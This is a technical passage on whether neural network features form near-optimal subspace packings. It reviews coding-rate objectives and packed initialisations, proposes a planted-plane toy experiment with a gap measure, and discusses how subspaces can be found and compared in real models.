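Some researchers train networks to give each class a subspace of its own. *Maximal coding rate reduction*, which *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020) introduced as a training principle, rewards activations that fill a large volume overall but a small volume within each class. Let the columns of Z be the activation vectors of M training examples, and let Zᵢ contain the Mᵢ examples of class i. The objective to maximise is

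½ log det(I + (d/(Mε²))ZZᵀ) − Σᵢ (Mᵢ/(2M)) log det(I + (d/(Mᵢε²))ZᵢZᵢᵀ),

where ε is the coding error allowed. The squared lengths of the vectors in each class must add up to Mᵢ. The paper proves that, given a maximum dimension for each class, the optimal class subspaces are perpendicular if the space has room for all of them. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states the theorem with the same condition.

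Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, studied a version that replaces the fixed lengths with a penalty on length. They prove that the class subspaces are perpendicular at every local maximum and that their dimensions add up to at most d. All other stationary points are saddles that gradient methods can escape. When space is short, the classes therefore lose dimensions, and some may lose all of them, but they never form a packing of partly overlapping subspaces.

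With fixed lengths, no class can shrink to zero, so classes must overlap when they outnumber the dimensions. For N classes of equal size, the objective is highest when each class lies on one line and the N lines form a tight frame. The first term depends only on ZZᵀ and is largest when ZZᵀ is a multiple of the identity, which any tight frame achieves. Each class's own term is smallest when its vectors all lie on one line. Four classes in a plane could therefore lie on four evenly spaced lines or on two perpendicular lines with two classes each, and the objective would be equally high. Like squared error, it rewards an even spread of energy, regardless of how close the closest pair is.

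The experiments have mostly checked whether classes are perpendicular. *Efficient Maximal Coding Rate Reduction by Variational Forms* (2022) trained networks on three image datasets and plotted the inner products between all pairs of training examples, where perpendicular classes would appear as separate blocks. In *ReduNet* (2021), the activations for each of CIFAR-10's ten image classes spanned more than ten dimensions. According to *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* (2026), researchers have also applied the objective to image segmentation and to generating images and text. Perpendicular subspaces in these networks show that training can follow an objective designed to separate classes, not that it finds a packing under an ordinary loss.

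### Networks that start with a packing

A network can also start training with a packing already in its weights. *Grassmannian Packings in Neural Networks* (Yap, Roberts and Prabhu, 2019) used computed sets of well-separated subspaces as the starting weights for the first layer of image classifiers. In one experiment, the layer's 64 filters corresponded to 64 three-dimensional subspaces of a 49-dimensional space. At most sixteen such subspaces can be mutually perpendicular, so separating all 64 was a nontrivial packing problem, which a separate program solved before training.

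The table gives the accuracy of that network on ten classes of everyday images, with and without weight decay.

| First layer | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random start | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Packing, then trained | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| Packing, kept fixed | 90.8% | 91.6% |
| Packing with rescaled weights, then trained | 92.8% | 91.5% |

The packed networks did better, and smaller networks also learned faster at first. After one pass through CIFAR-10, accuracy was 41.1% with a trainable packing and 33.6% with the standard initialization. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the distances between subspaces, because they had no control with equally scaled but poorly separated subspaces. Perpendicular vectors within each filter, or a different overall scale, could account for some of the gain.

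Yap and colleagues also chose the packings by the Fubini–Study distance, which is the angle whose cosine is the product of the cosines of all the principal angles. This distance reaches its maximum of 90° whenever one principal angle is 90°, even if the two subspaces share a line. A packing can therefore score well by this measure even though some signals lie entirely in two of its subspaces. The paper gives no distances between the subspaces after training, so it is unknown whether the trainable layers kept their packing.

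## How trained and real models could be tested

A small autoencoder is enough to test how training arranges planes when there are too many for all of them to be perpendicular to each other. Real models are harder to test because nobody knows their feature subspaces in advance and the angles between subspaces depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Planting planes in a toy model

The experiment plants N features of dimension k in d dimensions and makes them all equally frequent. For eighteen planes in four dimensions, each input consists of eighteen pairs of numbers, x₁ to x₁₈. An active feature has a random direction within its own plane and a strength between 0 and 1, and an inactive feature is a pair of zeros. The network computes

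h = Σᵢ Wᵢxᵢ,  zⱼ = Wⱼᵀh,  x′ⱼ = max(1 − θ/‖zⱼ‖, 0) zⱼ,

where each Wᵢ has four rows and two columns. Training adjusts the matrices and the shared threshold θ to reduce the squared error.

The output function shortens each zⱼ by θ, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than θ. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses this function in a method for finding subspaces in trained networks. The function treats all directions in a plane alike, whereas a ReLU on each coordinate would keep only one quadrant. Some threshold is necessary because with a linear readout every tight fusion frame has the same loss.

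The strengths must vary. If they were all 1 and only one feature was active at a time, long vectors and a high threshold would give zero loss for any set of planes in which no two share a line.

The full procedure is:

1. Train with exactly one active feature per input. Then repeat with independent features that are each active 1% or 5% of the time. About 8% and 38% of the non-empty inputs will then have two or more active features.
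2. Use at least 200 random starts per setting. If one start in fifty leads to the best arrangement, 200 starts have a 98% chance of including one.
3. Compute the two singular values of each Wᵢ. If either is close to zero, the network has dropped the feature or stored only a line.
4. Record the loss, the number of stored planes, their smallest squared chordal distance δ² and their largest overlap.
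5. Generate random sets for comparison. Dhillon and colleagues obtain a uniformly random subspace by filling a matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and making its columns perpendicular unit vectors.
6. Train the same network again, starting from the best known packing with each plane tilted by a few degrees.

The tilt in the last step matters because, by symmetry, the standard packing of eighteen planes is a stationary point of this loss once the common length and threshold are at their best values. A network that started exactly there would stay there, even if a small push would lead to a lower loss.

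### What to expect from eighteen planes

The mean distance between planes is almost useless for judging a packing. Random planes in four dimensions have a mean δ² of 1, and no set of eighteen planes can have a mean above 18/17, or about 1.059. Even a set containing duplicate planes can reach that maximum. The smallest δ² does separate these cases. It is 1 in the optimal packing, typically about 0.13 in eighteen random planes, and 0 in any set with duplicates.

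The next table also includes a set of isoclinic planes built from the best known code for eighteen points on an ordinary sphere. Conway and colleagues list the code's smallest angle as 49.56°. The last column gives the expected loss when one feature is active at a time, with the best shared length and threshold for each set. A network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 0.333.

| Eighteen planes in four dimensions | Mean δ² | Smallest δ² | Largest overlap | Loss |
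|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal packing by chordal distance | 1.059 | 1 | 1 | 0.267 |
| Isoclinic planes from the spherical code | 1.059 | 0.351 | 0.908 | 0.253 |
| Random planes, typical values | 1.00 | 0.13 | above 0.99 | 0.282 |
| Two perpendicular planes, nine copies each | 1.059 | 0 | 1 | 0.296 |

The loss rewards separation, but the chordal packing does not minimize it. The isoclinic planes have a lower loss because they leak equally in every direction. In the chordal packing, two planes can share a line, and a signal along that line leaks at full strength, so no threshold below full strength can block it.

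Dropping features also gives a competitive loss. Keeping six planes from the octahedral set and ignoring the other twelve features results in a loss of 0.266. A network that stores only six planes should therefore be compared with the best packing of six.

Four planes make a good preliminary test, because their equi-isoclinic arrangement is optimal by both chordal and spectral distance. Its loss is 0.075, compared with 0.167 for keeping two perpendicular planes and dropping the other two. If training fails to find this arrangement, a failure with eighteen planes will be hard to interpret.

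### A measure of the gap

A common scale would make results comparable across different numbers of features and dimensions. Let q be the largest overlap between any two features, in whatever sense the packing problem uses:

- the inner product for points
- its absolute value for lines
- the average leakage, 1 − δ²/k, for subspaces compared by chordal distance
- the cosine of the smallest principal angle for subspaces compared by spectral distance

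The gap is then

gap = (q − q_best)/(q_random − q_best),

where q_best comes from the best known packing and q_random is the median over random sets of the same size. The gap is 0 at the best known packing and 1 for a typical random set. A value above 1 is worse than random, and a negative value is a new record.

The isoclinic planes in the table have a gap of 0.75 by chordal distance, and the duplicates have a gap of 1.15. The isoclinic planes have a gap of 0 by spectral distance, and the chordal packing has a gap of 1. A test needs both versions of the gap, because either one alone could make a well-separated set look random.

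For single vectors, eight points at the corners of a cube have a gap of 0.10, and the Thomson antiprism has a gap of 0.08. A test must therefore measure the gap to within a few hundredths to distinguish either arrangement from the optimal code. The DINOv2 dictionary, with a coherence close to 1, has a gap of about 6 when its vectors are treated as lines.

One duplicate pair can determine the gap of an entire dictionary, and in some dictionaries such pairs come from unused entries. A second version of the gap avoids this by taking each feature's largest overlap with any other and using the median of these values as q. For this version, q is calculated the same way for the random and best known sets. If only a bound on the best packing is known, using it as q_best gives the largest gap the set could have.

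### Reading the outcomes

The comparison between the two kinds of start shows whether a poor packing comes from the search or from the loss.

| Random starts | Starts near the packing | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the packing | Return to it | Training finds a near-optimal packing |
| Stop elsewhere at a higher loss | Return to it | The search fails |
| Stop elsewhere at a lower loss | Return to it | The packing is a local minimum, but the loss favours another arrangement |
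| Stop elsewhere | Leave it for a lower loss | The loss favours another arrangement |

A gap below 0.05 in most runs, with all eighteen planes stored, would be strong evidence for near-optimality. In terms of chordal distance, the smallest δ² would be above about 0.96. A low gap in only the best of 200 runs would show that the loss permits a good packing but that training rarely reaches one.

Being better separated than random planes is much weaker evidence of near-optimality. By a rough estimate, only about one random set in 100,000 has a smallest δ² above 0.5, so a trained set could easily pass a significance test and still be far from optimal. Gaps near 1 by both distances, or planes that coincide, would count against near-optimality.

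The losses in the table predict the third or fourth outcome for the chordal packing when each input has one active feature. The best arrangement could change when several features are active at once, so the procedure includes the denser inputs.

### Finding subspaces in real models

In a real model, researchers first have to find the subspaces. An ordinary sparse autoencoder returns single directions, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways these can represent a curved feature. In capture, a small group of directions spans the feature's subspace. In tiling, many selective directions each cover a small piece of the feature and rarely activate together. Researchers can group the directions afterwards, but not by overlap, because that would build in the separation the test is meant to measure.

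The packing bounds depend on the number of features, which is also unknown. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that researchers choose the width of a dictionary, so the width is not an estimate of how many features the model has.

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 look for subspaces directly. Huang and Hahn's blocks are unsuitable for a packing test because they must be perpendicular and fill the whole space. In their toy model, the method therefore returned two six-dimensional blocks for groups that occupied five dimensions each. In language models, they started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions and merged those that shared too much information, so a plane would be only a small part of any block.

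Other methods let subspaces overlap. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* divides the dictionary into blocks, keeps only the few blocks with the largest activations, and penalises blocks that use many dimensions. It proves that, with unlimited data, minimising its objective recovers a planted feature's subspace.

The block-sparse featurizers in *Structuring Sparsity* also activate whole blocks. The Grassmannian version, one of three, gives each block a basis of perpendicular unit vectors and uses it for both encoding and decoding. On synthetic data with known features, the three versions recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each feature's contribution. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered 53%, and two other recent methods, SMixAE and MFA, recovered 71% and 38%. MFA assumes that each activation belongs to one component, which does not fit activations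 that are sums of several features.

In the image model DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when allowed sixteen. The model's activations have 768 dimensions, so at most 256 three-dimensional blocks can be perpendicular. The dictionaries had at least 4,096 blocks, too many for all of them to be perpendicular. For 4,096 random blocks, the average leakage between the closest pair is about 2.2%, while the bound allows a packing in which no pair exceeds roughly 0.4%. Researchers could calculate how far a trained dictionary is from the bound using the dictionary alone. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity suits language poorly, so a vision model is the better place to start.

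The dimension of a feature can be a matter of judgement. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one block represented the orientation of curves. Its strongest plane held 59% of the block's variance, a second plane 18% and a third 12%. Depending on the variance cut-off, this feature has two, four or six dimensions, and its distance from other features changes too.

### Split and unstable blocks

A method can also produce good separation by mistake. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained the Grassmannian version on 128 known features in 128 dimensions, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. Across ten random seeds, it reliably recovered lines, spheres, helices and tori, but it sometimes split other shapes between two blocks, even with exactly as many blocks as features.

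When a feature was split between two blocks, the blocks usually ended up nearly perpendicular. Early in training, both learned the same feature and their overlap rose to about twice the random level, but then they moved apart. In a packing test, such a pair would look like two well-separated features. Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that most of the features they tested in DINOv3 and CLIP, an image-and-text model, were split among several blocks.

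The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, prevents strongly overlapping blocks from being active together. It raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%. But because this rule depends on overlap, the resulting angles are not independent evidence about packing.

Before a packing test, researchers should merge blocks that describe the same feature, then keep only the blocks that reappear across seeds. They can match blocks between seeds by comparing when the blocks activate and then checking the principal angles between the matched subspaces. If a block moves by 20° from one seed to the next, a 5° difference between two features means little.

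### Unequal features and co-occurrence

Packing problems treat all subspaces alike, but real features differ in frequency and dimension. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but none of four selection rules sorted the features correctly. When they used only three-dimensional blocks, a single block sometimes absorbed up to three separate linear features.

One way to compare subspaces with different dimensions is to divide the overlap of each pair by its random expectation:

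d · tr(PᵢPⱼ)/(kᵢkⱼ).

This ratio averages 1 for independently chosen random subspaces, whatever their dimensions. It corrects for chance but does not give the best possible arrangement, which is unknown for most mixtures of dimensions. To compare against known packings, researchers would need a subset of features with the same dimension and similar frequencies.

The expected overlap between two features also depends on how often they appear together and whether their meanings are related. Researchers could therefore sort pairs by both, measuring co-occurrence relative to the rate expected by chance. If training separates features to avoid interference, overlap among pairs with unrelated meanings should fall as co-occurrence rises.

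The method for finding subspaces must distinguish features that share a subspace from features that merely occur together. In tests by Jerpelea and Ananthram, block-sparse featurizers had an average recovery of 0.77 when features were correlated. For two methods that group an ordinary autoencoder's directions by activation patterns, correlations lowered recovery from 0.60 to 0.41 and from 0.65 to 0.59.

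### Two null models

The simplest null model rotates each subspace independently to a random orientation, which tests whether the subspaces are better separated than random ones in the whole space. But activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so features confined to the highest-variance directions will overlap more than this model predicts.

A second null model draws random subspaces from the directions in which the activations vary. It multiplies each column of a Gaussian matrix by the square root of the activation covariance matrix Σ and then makes the columns perpendicular unit vectors.

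In a similar comparison from neuroscience, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another. The ten main dimensions of activity while a monkey prepared to reach were nearly perpendicular to the ten main dimensions during the reach. The overlap was also lower than for random subspaces that matched the covariance of the data. This is stronger evidence of active separation than low overlap alone, because ten random dimensions out of 127 would capture only about 8% of the variance anyway.

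The choice of null model can reverse a conclusion. For single directions drawn to match the covariance Σ, the mean squared overlap is roughly tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)². Suppose this is 1/50 in a space of 768 dimensions. Features with a mean squared overlap of 0.01 are then nearly eight times as crowded as uniformly random directions but half as crowded as covariance-matched ones.

Comparing a network with both baselines would show whether the network leaves dimensions underused and whether it separates features within the dimensions it uses. A comparison with the covariance-matched baseline alone cannot reveal underused dimensions, because that baseline has the same uneven spread across dimensions as the network's features.

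The method for finding subspaces needs its own control. Researchers can generate synthetic activations from randomly oriented subspaces, with realistic frequencies and covariance, and apply the method to them. If the recovered subspaces are further apart than the ones used to generate the data, the method has created some of the separation.

### Angles depend on coordinates

Even when subspaces are recovered perfectly, the angles between them are not unique. If a layer produces activations h and the next layer computes Wh, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix D. But if the columns of F are the feature vectors, their inner products change from FᵀF to FᵀDᵀDF. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first coordinate by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

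In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted such changes into trained networks and undid them in the next layer. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the overlaps between activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average, although every prediction stayed the same. In an image classifier, the average change was 0.05. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, the change rose to 0.08, and 37% of the activation vectors had a different nearest neighbour.

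These experiments changed one layer at a time in small networks. They show that predictions do not determine the angles, though training may still favour some angles over others. The architecture can also restrict which angles are possible. In the planted model, the same matrices encode and decode, so only rotations and reflections preserve its form. Many language models divide activations by their length, and an arbitrary stretch would change that length. Cain notes that normalisation and residual connections, which carry activations past a layer, may narrow the possibilities in larger models.

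One proposed standard is whitening, which multiplies activations by Σ^(−1/2) so that they vary equally in all directions. In whitened coordinates, the two null models become identical. However, whitening cannot provide evidence of a tight frame. If the features are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, Σ is proportional to FFᵀ, so whitening turns any set of vectors that spans the space into a tight frame, usually with vectors of unequal length.

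Other metrics suit different questions. Ordinary Euclidean angles suit a network whose architecture allows only rotations. The metric WᵀW, where W is the next layer's weight matrix, gives more importance to directions that the layer amplifies.

If the model's own readout vectors are known, interference can be measured without choosing a metric. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i and rⱼ the vector that a later layer uses to read feature j. Any change of coordinates D turns vᵢ into Dvᵢ and rⱼᵀ into rⱼᵀD⁻¹, so the interference rⱼᵀvᵢ stays the same. An autoencoder's encoder vectors are only a substitute for rⱼ, since the model may read the feature differently.

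Planes that coincide or share a line still do so after any change of coordinates. A change of coordinates also allows only limited freedom to improve a packing. For eighteen planes in four dimensions, it has nine free parameters, while the arrangement has 66, excluding rotations.

Researchers could therefore search for the coordinates that give the smallest gap. If the gap stayed large in all coordinates, the arrangement would be far from optimal under any choice of metric. A small gap found only through this search would be weaker evidence that the arrangement is close to optimal. Running the same search on random subspaces would show how much of the improvement came from the freedom to choose coordinates.
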